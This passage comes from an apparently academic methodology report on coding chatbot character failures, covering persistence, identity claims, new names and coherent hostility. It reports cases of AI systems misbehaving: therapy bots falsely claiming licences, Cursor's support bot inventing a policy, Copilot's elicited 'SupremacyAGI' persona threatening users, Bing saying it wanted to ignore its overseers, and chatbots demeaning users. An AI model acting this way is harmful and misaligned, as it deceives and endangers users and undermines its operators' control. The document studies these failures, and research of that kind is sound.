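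The most direct test of an objection is a failure that involved no hostility. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) investigates Paul, a personal agent that ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and talked with its user through Discord. After a series of automatic check-ins, the agent answered a greeting as if Paul were someone else and said it could not write to the user on Discord. The user contradicted it, and its next reply sounded like Paul again.

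A software fault caused the failure by dropping the agent's persona instructions after the first message. Repetition had seemed the likely cause because many near-identical check-ins had accumulated, but with the fault in place, one check-in had as much effect as fifteen, and 37 of 40 sessions failed. When the instructions accompanied every message, the agent never failed in 46 attempts, including an exact replay of the incident.

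Fraile Navarro then repeated the user's contradiction in the 37 failed sessions, and it restored normal conversation in 13. Even those recoveries were doubtful. In a larger follow-up, 18 agents that seemed to have recovered had to say whom the user was talking to, and only one answered as Paul. All 17 agents that had kept their instructions did. (Under the coding planned in advance, the figures were 0 of 18 and 15 of 17.)

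Paul fell back toward the default assistant and Harrow moved the other way, so the rates may not transfer. It is probably still true that a failure can continue after an objection because of a fault that no transcript shows, and that a return to normal manners doesn't prove the original character has returned.

In ContextEcho, Ding and colleagues inserted one short exchange reminding the model that it was an AI without preferences, and its average score rose from 1.54 to 2.91 out of 3. Reminders in the same format about unrelated matters, such as unit conversions, raised it to around 2. If a few lines can undo the effect of a long session, a stance that the model drops when the user protests may still have been a real change while it lasted.

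Specific corrections reduce persona drift more than general reminders do. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) ran 1,200 conversations of 28 turns in which recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played students with ADHD. Telling the model to remember its persona cut the rate of drift by 22 to 27 percent, and repeating the whole description cut it by 35 to 38 percent. Instructions that named the behaviour to correct cut it by 87 percent, but nothing eliminated it. The roles were assigned, and the corrections came from the researchers' software rather than the other speaker. Still, a user who says what is wrong probably gives the chatbot a better chance to stop than one who types "what?", so a stance that survives the clearer objection deserves more weight.

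#### Behaviour that survives objections without a change of character

Persistence bears on character failure only if the stance that persists is hostile or bizarre, because a chatbot can also hold a position against repeated objections while staying in character. In *Breakdowns in Conversational AI*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 2,980 dialogues between five chatbots and a simulated user. In half of them, the user escalated emotionally, moving from mild detachment through blame to open challenge. One recurring breakdown was the refusal loop, in which the user keeps arguing and the chatbot keeps repeating that it cannot encourage illegal behaviour. The refusal persists, but a polite refusal is expected of the assistant persona, and the chatbots generally scored highest on respectful tone.

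The escalation made breakdowns more common. The share of dialogues with at least one breakdown rose from 64 to 77 percent for GPT-4o and from 79 to 91 percent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. If a chatbot's replies get worse as the user gets angrier, the user's messages may explain the trend, so a coder should also record whether the user escalated. These figures need some caution because all five chatbots are now old and a model assigned the labels. Three people checked 100 of the labels, and a majority accepted 92 of them, but Cohen's kappa between pairs of checkers was only 0.20 to 0.35. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 as perfect agreement, and it tends to be low when nearly every answer is the same.

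### What a fresh conversation adds

If a stance reappears in a new conversation, copying from old replies cannot explain it, as long as nothing from the old conversation has carried over. However, many chatbots store notes about a user and place them in the prompt of each later session, as *PersistBench* (2026) describes. A note that the user "talks to Harrow" would be enough to carry over some of the old conversation. So would a pasted transcript, or a second user who had read about Harrow and tried to summon it.

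Even a clean recurrence tests something different from the other three forms. Harrow depends on the text of its conversation, so if it is absent the next day, that isn't evidence that it was never there. If it does come back, the cause is probably the model, its training or the operator's instructions.

A stance may also last because it is the model's ordinary manner. Ko and Geiping had copies of the same model debate 20 controversial topics over 20 turns. They converted each reply into a list of numbers representing its content and style, removed the average for the topic, and compared where the debates ended. Each model's debates ended in a region separate from that of the most similar model. When the researchers repeated selected debates with three random seeds, they ended in similar places. The regions remained when neither copy had a side to defend. Grok 4.1 was the most adversarial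 model in these debates, with the most negativity and the least agreement.

A recurring manner can be much stranger than that. Ko and Geiping cite an earlier Anthropic report that in more than 90 percent of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4, the copies went from discussing philosophy and thanking each other to exchanging symbols. A coder who had read only one such transcript would reasonably call it bizarre, but after reading a hundred would call it typical of the model, though perhaps still a departure from the character the developer specified.

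These debates involved only models, and a model's final reply depended on its partner. When two different models debated, their final replies were on average 24 percent closer together than when each had debated itself. A person may well influence a chatbot in a similar way, so a stance that recurs with different users is more informative than one that recurs with the same user.

### When the record stops after one reply

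Requiring persistence creates the opposite error. If the woman in the Harrow example had closed the window after the sixth reply, a coder who required more than one hostile reply would have classified the case as an isolated output.

Records stop early for ordinary reasons. People who have just been insulted leave, operators cut sessions off, and journalists quote only the worst line. Sometimes the chatbot ends the exchange. *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse* (2026) tested assistants over five turns with users who made legitimate requests abusively, and one possible response was to announce that the interaction was over. Software can also remove replies. In the Paul case, Fraile Navarro found that the delivery system would have discarded 9 of 37 failed replies without the user knowing.

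Treating these cases as if the stance had ended distorts the count. Suppose that 100 conversations contain a hostile reply. Of these, 60 end there, 30 continue with a normal reply, and 10 continue with more hostility. A coder who marks the 60 as "absent" will report that hostility lasts in 10 percent of cases. Leaving them out gives 25 percent, but this assumes that hostility would have continued at the same rate in the conversations that ended, and the worst replies may be the most likely to drive people away. From the records alone, the coder can conclude only that the figure is between 10 and 70 percent.

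A normal reply at the end of a record doesn't rule out a character failure either, since models with emergent misalignment also give acceptable answers. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026), the share of harmful answers rose for every such model when the researchers picked the worst of ten attempts instead of using a single attempt.

### A proposed rule

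Under this rule, the coder starts from the first hostile or bizarre reply in the record and, for each of the four forms, looks for a point where the stance could have ended. For repetition, that point is the next reply. For the other three, the points are the chatbot's answer to an unrelated message, its answer to an objection, and a new conversation without stored notes or pasted text.

- **Present:** the record shows at least one such occasion, and the stance continued.
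- **Absent:** the record shows at least one such occasion, and the stance had gone every time.
- **Not determinable:** the record shows no such occasion, or leaves out what the chatbot replied.

The coder then gives the conversation a single value for the marker "lasting stance". The marker is present if the stance continued after a change of topic or an objection. It is absent if the stance continued after neither and the record contains a later reply without it. In all other cases it is not determinable, including when the record shows a run of hostile replies with no change of topic or objection. The coder records recurrence in a separate column because it concerns a series of conversations rather than a single one.

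| Case | Repetition | Change of topic | Objection | Fresh conversation | Lasting stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dinner plan | present | absent | present | not determinable | present |
| Single insult over the cover letter | absent | not determinable | absent | not determinable | absent |
| Harrow | present | present | present | not determinable | present |
| Harrow, window closed after the sixth reply | not determinable | not determinable | not determinable | not determinable | not determinable |

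The dinner plan is the debatable row, because that chatbot became polite again as soon as the subject changed. A stricter rule would count a stance as lasting only if it survived a change of topic, which would protect better against copying. But someone who has just been insulted is more likely to protest or leave than to change the subject, so the stricter rule would probably leave most real cases undetermined. Keeping the columns separate means a later researcher can still apply it.

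If a news report says a chatbot was "repeatedly" hostile, the coder should infer only that the hostility recurred, unless the report also describes what the user did in between. If the user asked for a hostile character, the coder should mark the stance as elicited and leave its persistence out of the judgement.

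## What do identity claims and a new name show?

A coder needs several replies to judge whether a stance lasted, but can spot a claim about identity or a new name in one sentence. These two markers are therefore appealing when the record is short. They are also easy to overrate, because chatbots say false things about themselves for many reasons, and companies deliberately give them names and life stories.

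### Three kinds of identity claim

A chatbot can make claims about what it is, what it wants, and its role or credentials. Only some of these claims depart from the assistant persona.

A system may claim to be human, to be conscious or to have a hidden self. The assistant persona describes itself as an AI, so a claim to be human, such as Qwen made under steering, contradicts that persona. The same claim is much less remarkable on Character.AI, a platform where people chat with characters that users create. Hengesbach and Winters (2026) report in *No license required* that chatbots there may say they are human when asked and may refer to a past of their own. A character designed to seem human is still in character when it says it is human.

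Claims to be conscious are harder to classify, since nobody can check them and developers may want different answers. A chatbot that says it is unsure whether it has experiences could well be behaving as intended. Claiming to have a hidden self is a much clearer departure from intended behavior. When Harrow calls the polite assistant a costume, it rejects the assistant persona outright. Ordinary factual errors rarely involve such a rejection.

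Whether a claim about wants indicates a character failure depends on what the model says it wants. "I want to help you finish this letter" is normal assistant talk, and a model in ContextEcho that named Python as its favourite language did nothing alarming. Fortune (2023) reports that Bing's chatbot told a journalist in February 2023 that it wanted to make its own rules, destroy whatever it liked and ignore the team that ran it. No developer would specify that last want for an assistant.

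Claims about role or credentials, such as a job title or a licence, are usually ordinary false statements. Making up a licence number is much like making up a reference for an essay. These claims are harder to judge when someone has told the chatbot to play a professional.

### Meta's unlicensed therapists

Meta's AI Studio lets Instagram users create their own chatbots. In 404 Media's *Instagram's AI Chatbots Lie About Being Licensed Therapists*, a reporter describes telling one of them about severe depression and asking whether it was a licensed therapist. The chatbot said yes and, when asked about its credentials, invented a doctorate, a board certification, more than ten years of experience and a licence number. Most of the therapy chatbots the reporter pressed did something similar.

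An ordinary assistant would have said that it was software, and claiming a licence implies being human, so by that standard the chatbot departed from its character. Judged against its specification, however, it told a serious falsehood while in character. Its makers had asked for a therapist, and a real therapist has a licence. The model kept a warm tone throughout and filled in details that the role seemed to call for.

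404 Media's *AI Therapy Bots Are Conducting 'Illegal Behavior,' Digital Rights Organizations Say* describes a harder test by the Consumer Federation of America, an association of consumer groups. The group built a chatbot on Meta's platform and instructed it not to say that it was licensed. The chatbot said it was licensed in North Carolina and working on getting licensed in Florida, and it gave a fake licence number when asked. This time the claim broke an explicit instruction about the character. Even so, the chatbot remained a friendly therapist in every other way, and no reader would recognise a second character in the exchange. It seems to have followed the usual attributes of a therapist over one line of its instructions.

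According to the same report, Meta's terms forbid using its chatbots to solicit professional advice, so the platform's rules, the creator's description and the creator's specific instructions can all conflict. To judge character, the coder should use the creator's description and instructions, since those define who the chatbot is supposed to be. The platform's rules matter more for judging whether anyone did something wrong.

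Meta later added a scripted reply saying that the chatbot is not licensed. The reply now appears when a user types "licensed therapist", even in chatbots that have nothing to do with therapy. So a correct statement about identity can come from a filter and provide no evidence about the chatbot's character. The script would do nothing about Harrow, which also shows how different the two failures are.

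Existing records mostly classify these claims as falsehoods. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1108*, on the therapy chatbots on Meta and Character.AI, is machine-labeled "false or misleading information" and lists the outcome as unintentional. 404 Media's *Senators Demand Meta Answer For AI Chatbots Posing as Licensed Therapists* reports that four US senators used the term "blatant deception", but a coder can see only that the claims were false.

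Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, use a category closer to the identity marker. They coded 695 incidents for 12 kinds of breakdown between people and AI systems. One kind, "unclear agent role", applied to 88 incidents and covers users who do not know that they are dealing with an AI or what role it is playing. In 63 of these incidents the user was involved at every step, and the confusion most often came from claims the system made about itself. The two coders agreed more closely on this category than on any other, with a kappa of 0.93, compared with 0.74 for gradual drift in behaviour. They had developed the codebook together, which probably helped. The category is broader than a marker for identity claims, because it includes a bot that posted on Reddit for a week without anyone noticing it was a bot.

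One case shows why harm is weak evidence of a character failure. A persona chatbot told a 76-year-old man with cognitive impairment that it was real and gave him an address where they could meet. He died while trying to get there. Nothing in the account suggests that the chatbot had stopped behaving as the character it was set up to be.

### Asked, led or unprompted

The weight of an identity claim also depends on what the user had just said. All five of Lu and colleagues' identity questions asked the model directly who or what it was, so their results show how a steered model answers such questions, but not how often it would raise the subject itself.

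A chatbot asked a direct question such as "who are you?" will almost always make some claim about its identity, so the presence of a claim is uninformative. Its content can still be informative, because a chatbot that replies "I am what they hid from you" has not given the easy, correct answer available to an assistant.

Leading questions are more of a problem because the user supplies part of the answer. Bing's chatbot listed its wants after the journalist asked about its "shadow self", Carl Jung's term for the repressed part of a person. Chatbots often agree with users, and one could accept the premise of a question for that reason alone. Hengesbach and Winters found that all five therapist characters they tested on Character.AI flattered and agreed with their test user, sometimes endorsing harmful ideas. So a chatbot's agreement with a suggestion about its identity is weak evidence that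 its character has changed.

Identity claims are strongest when they are unprompted. Harrow's claim was unprompted, because the woman had only objected to an insult. If she had asked "what is wrong with you?", the claim would have been prompted, since any literal reply would describe the chatbot. The coder should check the whole conversation for prompts, not just the latest message, because a user who asks about hidden selves in the second turn may get the answer in the tenth.

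### Where did the name come from?

A name has one advantage over other identity claims, which is that a coder can sometimes trace it. Five origins seem worth distinguishing.

- **The user.** The name appears in a user's message before the chatbot applies it to itself.
- **The deployer's instructions.** Whoever set up the chatbot gave it the name.
- **The developer's internal label.** A project name reached the model through its instructions or training. "Sydney", the name that Bing's chatbot used in 2023, was an early code name for the product.
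- **Press coverage that the system retrieved.** According to an xAI statement that Willison quotes, users who asked Grok 4 for its surname set off a web search, which turned up a meme about "MechaHitler".
- **The system, unprompted.** The chatbot produced the name and no earlier source exists.

The coder should look for evidence of the first four before settling on the last. An unprompted name is the only one that suggests the chatbot has come up with a new identity, but it is also the hardest to establish, because outsiders rarely see a chatbot's full instructions. Once a name has been in the news, it can also enter the text on which developers train later models, and a later chatbot could then produce it without a search. The coder should therefore not call a name unprompted if it was already public when the conversation took place.

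When a name became part of the character also matters more than who invented it. eWeek gave AI Studio the single word "Therapist" as a description, and the tool generated the name "Mindful Maven". Because that name was set before any conversation started, a chatbot that introduces itself as Mindful Maven is using its assigned name.

#### Cursor's "Sam"

In April 2025, some customers of Cursor, an AI coding assistant made by Anysphere, found that switching devices logged them out. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that those who wrote to customer support received an email from "Sam" saying that this was expected under a new login policy. Sam was an AI system, and it had made up the policy.

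Goldman does not report who chose the name, but a name on a company's support emails most plausibly came from the company. A later customer post, *How to get a human reply*, describes the replies as coming from "Cursor's AI Support Assistant". The label had changed while the job stayed the same, which also suggests that the company chose it. On this reading, Sam was not a new identity, and it showed no hostility either. The failure was that it invented a policy, and it otherwise behaved like a support agent.

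Some of the anger was nevertheless about the name. Cassie Kozyrkov, formerly Google's chief decision scientist, criticised Cursor for not telling users that Sam was a bot. The ordinary first name had led people to believe they were writing to a human, though the system apparently never claimed to be one. A name can mislead users about whether they are talking to a human even when it is not evidence that the chatbot's character has changed.

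#### The personas xAI wrote for Grok

In August 2025, 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that the website of xAI's chatbot Grok was revealing the instructions for its characters, including a romantic companion called Ani, a therapist, a doctor and a "crazy conspiracist". In the text published as *xAI Ani System Prompt*, Ani is 22, grew up in a tiny town and had a small dog named Dominus. If Ani tells a user about this childhood, it is making a false claim that the developer wrote.

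The conspiracist's instructions also tell the chatbot that it sincerely believes its theories. A coder who took strong conviction as a sign that the character had changed would be wrong, because xAI had written the conviction into the role. Another companion, Bad Rudy, is a foul-mouthed red panda, so rude language is in character for it, as it was for the invented quizmaster Grudge.

The therapist is harder to judge. *Grok cant decide if its therapist companion is a therapist or not* (2025) reports that users saw a disclaimer that Grok is not a therapist, while hidden instructions told it to respond as though it were a real authority on mental health. If the chatbot claimed to be a therapist, it would contradict xAI's public disclaimer but follow xAI's instructions. The hidden instructions are the better standard for its character, but outside coders could not have used them before the leak.

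People who agree on the facts may still disagree about whether a designed persona is an incident. The OECD's *Leaked Grok AI Prompts Reveal Risky and Harmful Personas* groups news articles about the leak and automatically labels each one. It labels TechCrunch's article an incident and 404 Media's a hazard, on the grounds that only TechCrunch's described harm that had already happened.

#### Microsoft Copilot in February 2024

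In February 2024, users of Microsoft's Copilot shared a prompt that brought out a godlike character. Windows Central's *Meet Microsoft Copilot's "evil twin," SupremacyAGI* reproduces it. The user asks whether they can still call the chatbot Copilot, because they dislike its new name, SupremacyAGI, and being legally required to worship it. The user says they would rather be equals and friends. In one widely shared reply, Copilot insisted on the new name, called itself the user's superior and master, and threatened severe consequences for disobedience. The person who posted that reply said it had taken a few tries to get.

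Under the origin test, the name, the worship and the legal obligation came from the user. Copilot added details, including a "Supremacy Act of 2024" and an army of drones. People were sharing the message because it produced SupremacyAGI, so someone who pastes it in to see what happens is in effect asking for that character, even though the message literally asks for friendship. The coder should mark the name and the claim to superiority as elicited. The threats need a separate judgement because the user's message did not supply them.

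Microsoft called the persona "an exploit, not a feature" in a statement quoted by the Daily Dot. The company also said that users had crafted prompts to get past its safety systems. *Chatbots keep going rogue, as Microsoft probes AI-powered Copilot* (Davalos and Bass, 2024) reports that one of these users, the data scientist Colin Fraser, disputed this. He had asked Copilot whether to "end it all", and it first encouraged him to live, then suggested that he might have nothing to live for. Fraser said there was nothing sneaky about the prompt. A company has an interest in describing bad behaviour as elicited, so the coder should use the user's messages, where available, to judge whether it was.

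The chatbot used no new name in that reply. In another exchange, a user who reported having PTSD asked Copilot to avoid emojis. Copilot used them repeatedly, introduced itself as "Copilot, an AI companion", and said it did not care whether the user lived or died. Windows Central says this user was exploring the SupremacyAGI prompt, but Davalos and Bass mention only the request about emojis. Either way, the chatbot gave some of the cruellest replies of that episode under its ordinary name.

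The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot AI Exploit Causes Threatening and Manipulative Responses* summarises the godlike persona and the messages to users with PTSD together, and leaves out the name SupremacyAGI. A coder working from that summary could easily attribute the emoji exchange to the persona.

### Why reporters like names

A name is the easiest of the four markers to find. It is short, it usually survives quotation and paraphrase, and two coders can agree that it is there even if they disagree about the chatbot's attitude. It is harder to interpret, because none of the names in these cases is clearly one that a chatbot came up with by itself. Even Qwen's "Alex Carter", in Lu and colleagues' steering experiment, followed an instruction to play a debugger.

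Names are useful to reporters for much the same reasons they are easy to code. They fit in a headline, and they turn a collection of odd replies into a story about someone. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) leads with the name, as does Windows Central's article. The *'Bing Sydney AI' directory*, an online bibliography, lists several more headlines that use a name or an "alternate personality", along with some that only call Bing creepy or unhinged. Names can also pass from the coverage into the databases. The AI Incident Database's *Cursor AI support bot ("Sam")* is an entry for the system itself, under the name customers saw.

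This preference could distort what coders see. Suppose 200 character failures occur and the chatbot adopts a new name in 60 of them. Reporters cover half of the named cases and one in twenty of the others, which produces 30 reports with a name and 7 without. A new name then appears in 81 percent of the published cases, but in only 30 percent of all the failures. A coder who learned to identify character failures from those reports would expect a name and would be too slow to recognise a case without one.

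If reporters choose cases only by whether there is a name, their selection makes names look more necessary for a character failure than they are. It does not make names look like a more reliable sign of one, because the share of named episodes that are really character failures is the same in the news as in reality.

### One marker or two?

A new name is often part of an identity claim. When a chatbot says that the assistant was a costume and that its name is Harrow, a coder who treats the claim and the name as separate markers records both from one sentence. Lu and colleagues' steering changed names and life stories together, which also suggests the markers often have the same cause.

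Treating a claim to a hidden self and a new name as independent evidence could seriously overstate the case for a changed character. Suppose that, on its own, the claim multiplies the odds of a changed character by 20 and the name multiplies them by 10. If the two were independent, together they would multiply the odds by 200. But among chatbots that have already claimed a hidden self, perhaps 60 percent of those with a changed character also give a name, and 40 percent of the rest do so because a name suits the story. The name then multiplies the odds by only 1.5, for a combined factor of 30.

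On the other hand, each marker often appears without the other. Bing's statements about its wants did not depend on a name. Sam had a name but, as far as the reports show, never claimed to be human. Merging the markers would put these cases in one category, and coders would no longer record where a name came from, which is the best way to tell an assigned identity from a new one. If the chatbot uses the name again after a change of topic, and the user hasn't repeated it, the coder also has some reason to think that the same character is still present, although the chatbot may only be copying its earlier reply.

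Coders would do better to record an identity claim and a new name separately but count them as one sign when they first appear in the same reply. If the chatbot later uses the name without prompting from the user, that can count as some additional evidence.

### Proposed rules

For the identity marker, the coder quotes the claim, records which of the three kinds it is, and notes whether the user asked a direct question, supplied the answer or did neither.

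- **Present:** the chatbot claims to be or to want something that conflicts with its assigned character. If no special character is known or suspected, the standard is the ordinary assistant persona.
- **Absent:** the record contains the chatbot's replies and they include no such claim. Claims about role or credentials go in a separate column and do not make the marker present.
- **Not determinable:** the record paraphrases the claim too loosely to classify, or the chatbot was playing a character whose instructions are unknown.

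For the name marker, the coder records the name, its probable origin, and whether the evidence for that origin is direct or inferred.

- **Present:** the chatbot calls itself by a name that is neither the product's name nor one that the deployer assigned.
- **Absent:** the record contains the chatbot's replies and it uses no such name.
- **Not determinable:** the record does not show that the chatbot used the name for itself, or gives no indication of whether the deployer assigned it.

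If the user supplied a claim or name, the coder treats it as elicited and leaves it out of the judgement about character failure. If a name came from an internal label or press coverage, the coder keeps it in the record but gives it little weight on its own. The coder counts a name as unprompted only if there is a record of the whole conversation up to its first use and no other source for the name is apparent.

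| Case | Identity claim | New name |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's therapist chatbot, as 404 Media tested it | absent (credentials only, after a direct question) | absent |
| Cursor's "Sam" | absent | absent (deployer, inferred) |
| Grok's Ani describing its childhood | absent (assigned life story) | absent (deployer) |
| Copilot as SupremacyAGI | present, elicited | present, elicited (user) |
| Harrow | present, unprompted | present, unprompted |

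## When is hostility a coherent attitude toward the user?

A chatbot can become hostile to its user without taking a new name or claiming to be something other than an assistant, as Copilot did in the exchange about emojis. A coder could still recognise a changed character there if the hostility forms a coherent attitude toward that user. To judge this, coders need definitions of "hostility toward the user" and "coherent" that don't depend on how sinister the replies feel.

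### Offensive, harmful or hostile

News reports use words like "toxic" and "abusive" for several different things. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for jokes about some nationality and it writes them. The jokes are offensive to other people, but the chatbot is obliging the user. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists OpenAI's rules for its models, with separate entries for abuse and for hateful content about protected groups.

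Harmful advice often comes in a friendly tone, with nothing to suggest a hostile character. Asked whether it was all right to leave rubbish hanging from a branch in a park without bins, ChatGPT blamed the park and called the litterer "commendable" for looking for a bin (Fortune, 2026). Advice like this does more damage the more the user trusts the chatbot. PBS quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that some young people feel they can't make any decision without telling ChatGPT what is going on.

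A single insult, like the one over the cover letter, attacks the user, but one reply can't show whether there is a continuing reason for the attack.

Swearing is poor evidence of hostility toward the user. The Russian site Lifehacker's *ChatGPT начал ругаться матом* ("ChatGPT has started swearing") describes a journalist who complained to ChatGPT about the characters in a television series. ChatGPT adopted the journalist's tone and swore about the characters too, but not at the journalist. OpenAI's guidelines tell the model to avoid profanity by default but let the context or the user's style override that default, so the chatbot was probably in character.

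Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, measured the overlap between toxic content and hostility directed at the chatbot, although they studied users' messages and not the replies. They ran two detectors over about 1.5 million user messages from 2023. One was a list of phrases typical of insults, threats and pressure aimed at the assistant, and the other was a set of moderation labels for harassment and hate. The two barely agreed (kappa = 0.12). Of 223 sampled messages that only the moderation labels caught, 8.1 percent were aimed at the assistant, and most of the others asked it to write something toxic. The phrase list did badly on swearing, as only about one in nine of the sampled messages it flagged for profanity was real abuse of the assistant.

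A user's hostile words counted as real abuse only if they were in the user's own voice and addressed to the assistant, which excluded quotations, fiction and translation. The same test works for a chatbot's hostility toward the user. A reply is hostile if the chatbot, in its own voice, insults, threatens or demeans the person it is talking to. The coder also has to check whether the user asked for the hostility. When Gizmodo asked ChatGPT to be mean, it produced a string of retorts addressed to "you", which count as elicited.

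### Two conversations about a train

A man asks a chatbot for a morning train to Leeds. It suggests the 9.14 and says that he writes like a child. When he asks how much luggage he can bring, it tells him and adds that his holidays must be dull. When he asks whether the train sells sandwiches, it says yes and calls him a coward.

In a second version, the man checks the first answer and points out that the train leaves at 9.15. The chatbot replies that he has embarrassed it over one minute. He asks about luggage, and it gives him the limit and says he will no doubt check that too. He asks about sandwiches, and it says that a man who checks everything can find his own lunch, unless he apologises for correcting it about the train. When he apologises, it tells him he should have done so two questions earlier.

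Both chatbots are hostile toward the same person three times or more. Only the second is coherent, and a coder can point to the features that make it so:

- Every hostile reply has the same target, the user.
- The replies share a grievance or an aim. A grievance is a complaint about something the user did or is, here the correction. An aim is something the chatbot wants from the user, here an apology.
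- Later replies build on earlier ones, which means that they refer back to the grievance or aim and add something to it.

A quick way to check whether the hostility builds is to imagine the hostile remarks in a different order. In the first conversation, "coward" could come before "writes like a child" and nobody would notice. In the second, "two questions late" makes sense only after the chatbot has demanded an apology.

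The coherent conversation is also more polite. An abuse filter would probably catch at least one word in the first conversation and none in this one, so a coder who ranked the two by toxicity would put them in the wrong order.

Whether the hostility builds over the conversation matters because models tend to copy their own earlier replies. A chatbot that complains about the correction three times in the same words may only be copying. Copying less easily explains why the chatbot treats unrelated topics, such as luggage and sandwiches, as new reasons to make the same complaint.

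### The Lancaster study

In April 2026 a study of ChatGPT and verbal abuse received wide coverage. Lancaster University's *AI can give as good as it gets ... or better*, a press release, announced that AI systems "can learn to seek revenge". The study itself is by two linguists at the university, Tantucci and Culpeper (2026), and its title is *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?*

The researchers used five real arguments over parking spaces that people had filmed and posted on YouTube. At each step, they gave ChatGPT the argument so far and asked for the most plausible response by one of the speakers to another. They then asked it to explain its choice. This produced five sets of replies to compare with the human arguments, but the paper doesn't give the total number of replies. The paper calls the model ChatGPT 4.0. OpenAI told Euronews that it was GPT-4o, which is no longer available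 (Desmarais, 2026, *ChatGPT mirrors abusive language in heated conversations, study finds*).

The researchers scored every turn by counting features:

impoliteness = 2 × (stock impolite phrases) + (impolite words) + (1 if it says "you") + (length, rescaled).

"Idiot" on its own scores 3 before length, as one impolite word and one stock phrase.

People were ruder than ChatGPT by about 0.53 points a turn. The paper gives two different ranges of uncertainty for this gap, but both lie above zero. ChatGPT used sarcasm and other implied insults more often, in 27 percent of its turns compared with 9 percent of human turns. It matched the rudeness of the preceding turn about as closely as people did. Its rudeness rose by 0.08 points a turn, or about one point every dozen turns. Late in one dispute, it had one man call the other a "speccy little gobshite" and the other threaten to scratch his car.

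ChatGPT was writing this abuse as lines for other people, not aiming it at its user. In that dispute it wrote for both sides, giving the insult to the driver and the threat to the man filming him. Between the abusive lines, it explained its choices in calm, rather academic prose and sometimes asked the researchers to confirm that the material was for an academic project, so the assistant persona seems to have been present throughout.

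The escalation is also less surprising than the coverage suggested. Tantucci and Culpeper note that human disputes of this kind usually get worse from turn to turn, and ChatGPT was continuing real ones, so a model that simply predicted people well would produce the same escalation. The researchers think ChatGPT's safeguards gave way as the hostile text accumulated, and they may be right that it became more willing to write abuse. But the study's design can't distinguish that from accurate prediction, and neither would be an attitude toward the user.

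The OECD incident monitor's entry, *ChatGPT Escalates to Abusive Language in Hostile Conversations, Study Finds*, classes the study as a hazard because no harm had occurred. Its summary says that ChatGPT mirrored abuse when exposed to hostility, but omits that ChatGPT was speaking for the people in a dispute. Anyone coding from the summary would reasonably conclude that ChatGPT had abused its users.

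### When the user was hostile first

Cawley (2026), in *Don't get irrit-AI-ted*, reports that a third of US chatbot users have sworn at or insulted a chatbot. But Zeng and colleagues estimate that mistreatment of the assistant, including attempts to pressure it into breaking its rules, accounts for only 0.9 percent of user messages on a site where people went to test models. If a chatbot answers an insult with an insult, should a coder count it as hostile?

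On one view, retaliating against a rude user is a character failure, because an assistant should stay civil and a user who insults it is not asking to be insulted back. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) includes a grading rubric that takes this approach. The test messages are deliberately rude, and a reply that mocks or insults the user counts as a loss of composure even if it also completes the task. In *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026), a study in which chatbots talked with people who had posted toxic comments, 21 percent of the conversations involved trolling or hostility from the participant, and the chatbots typically remained calm. Retaliation is therefore a departure from normal behaviour rather than an automatic response to abuse.

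The other answer is that returning a user's rudeness doesn't show a coherent attitude, because the user's message already explains the reply. Tantucci and Culpeper describe a general pressure in human conversation to match the other person's politeness or rudeness, and a model trained on human conversation will have learned it. A shop assistant who snaps at an abusive customer has behaved badly but hasn't become a different person. If the chatbot is rude for exactly as long as the user is, there is no evidence in the record that it has a hostile attitude of its own.

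The second answer is closer to right for separating one harmful reply from a character failure, but it shouldn't excuse everything that follows an insult. Suppose the man with the train calls the chatbot stupid, it calls him stupid back, and then he calms down and asks about luggage. If it answers civilly, it was only mirroring his hostility. If it mocks him for what he called it earlier, its grievance has outlasted his hostility and started to grow. So a coder should record mirrored hostility as hostility, but count it as coherent only if it continues after the user becomes civil or draws on a grievance other than the user's rudeness.

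A chatbot that says it won't respond to insults is setting a boundary, which isn't hostile because it neither insults nor threatens anyone. By the last turn of the tests in *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse*, Claude Fable 5 was objecting to the user's tone in 47 of 48 conversations, and in all 48 it said it was still available to help. It did little further work on the task, which a frustrated user might well describe as hostile.

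### Did Bing Chat have a consistent flavour?

Some people who studied Bing Chat in early 2023 made a stronger argument for a coherent attitude, based on many conversations with different users. They conceded that users had often provoked it, such as by calling it "kiddo" or having it look up someone who had written about its hidden instructions. But they pointed out that these messages did not ask for hostility, and that the same messages would have produced nothing similar from ChatGPT or Claude. Bing also reacted to different users in the same defensive, easily wounded way. Since the users had little in common, this manner must have come mostly from the model or from Microsoft's instructions.

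One objection is that Bing's hostility seems coherent only because readers remember the replies that fit a pattern. Suppose one in ten of Bing's hostile replies sounded wounded and the rest were hostile in no particular way. If people shared the wounded ones twenty times as often as the others, 69 percent of the hostile replies in circulation would sound wounded. Critics at the time made a similar objection to one widely read collection of examples. It consisted largely of threats and hostility, although most of the behavior Microsoft didn't want from Bing was probably more mundane, such as inventing sources.

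The users may also have been more alike than they seemed. Zeng and colleagues found that models differed greatly in how much harassment they received, and that most of the difference was already present in users' first messages, before the models had replied. Some models attract people who want to provoke them, as Bing surely did after the first headlines. Bing could also search the web and read descriptions of its own supposed personality.

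Evidence from before the headlines avoids these problems. Willison (2023), in *20th February 2023*, links to a complaint that a user in India posted on a Microsoft forum in November 2022, a week before ChatGPT launched. The chatbot had argued with the user and written "I do not need or want your feedback." Press coverage could not have suggested that tone. A member of the Bing team had said that the system ran for a year in several countries, mainly India and Indonesia, without complaints of this type, so the thread also shows how easily such cases go unrecorded. It is only one case, though, and people presumably noticed it in February because it resembled what was then in the news.

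A proper test of the claim about Bing would send the same provocations to several models and keep every reply. *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse* comes close, though it studied later models and did not code retaliation. Under identical abuse, Gemini 3.1 Pro declared the conversation over in half of its final replies and never objected to the user's tone, while Claude Fable 5 almost always objected and never ended the conversation outright. Models can therefore have characteristic reactions to abuse, which makes the claim about Bing plausible, but the surviving screenshots are too selective to establish it.

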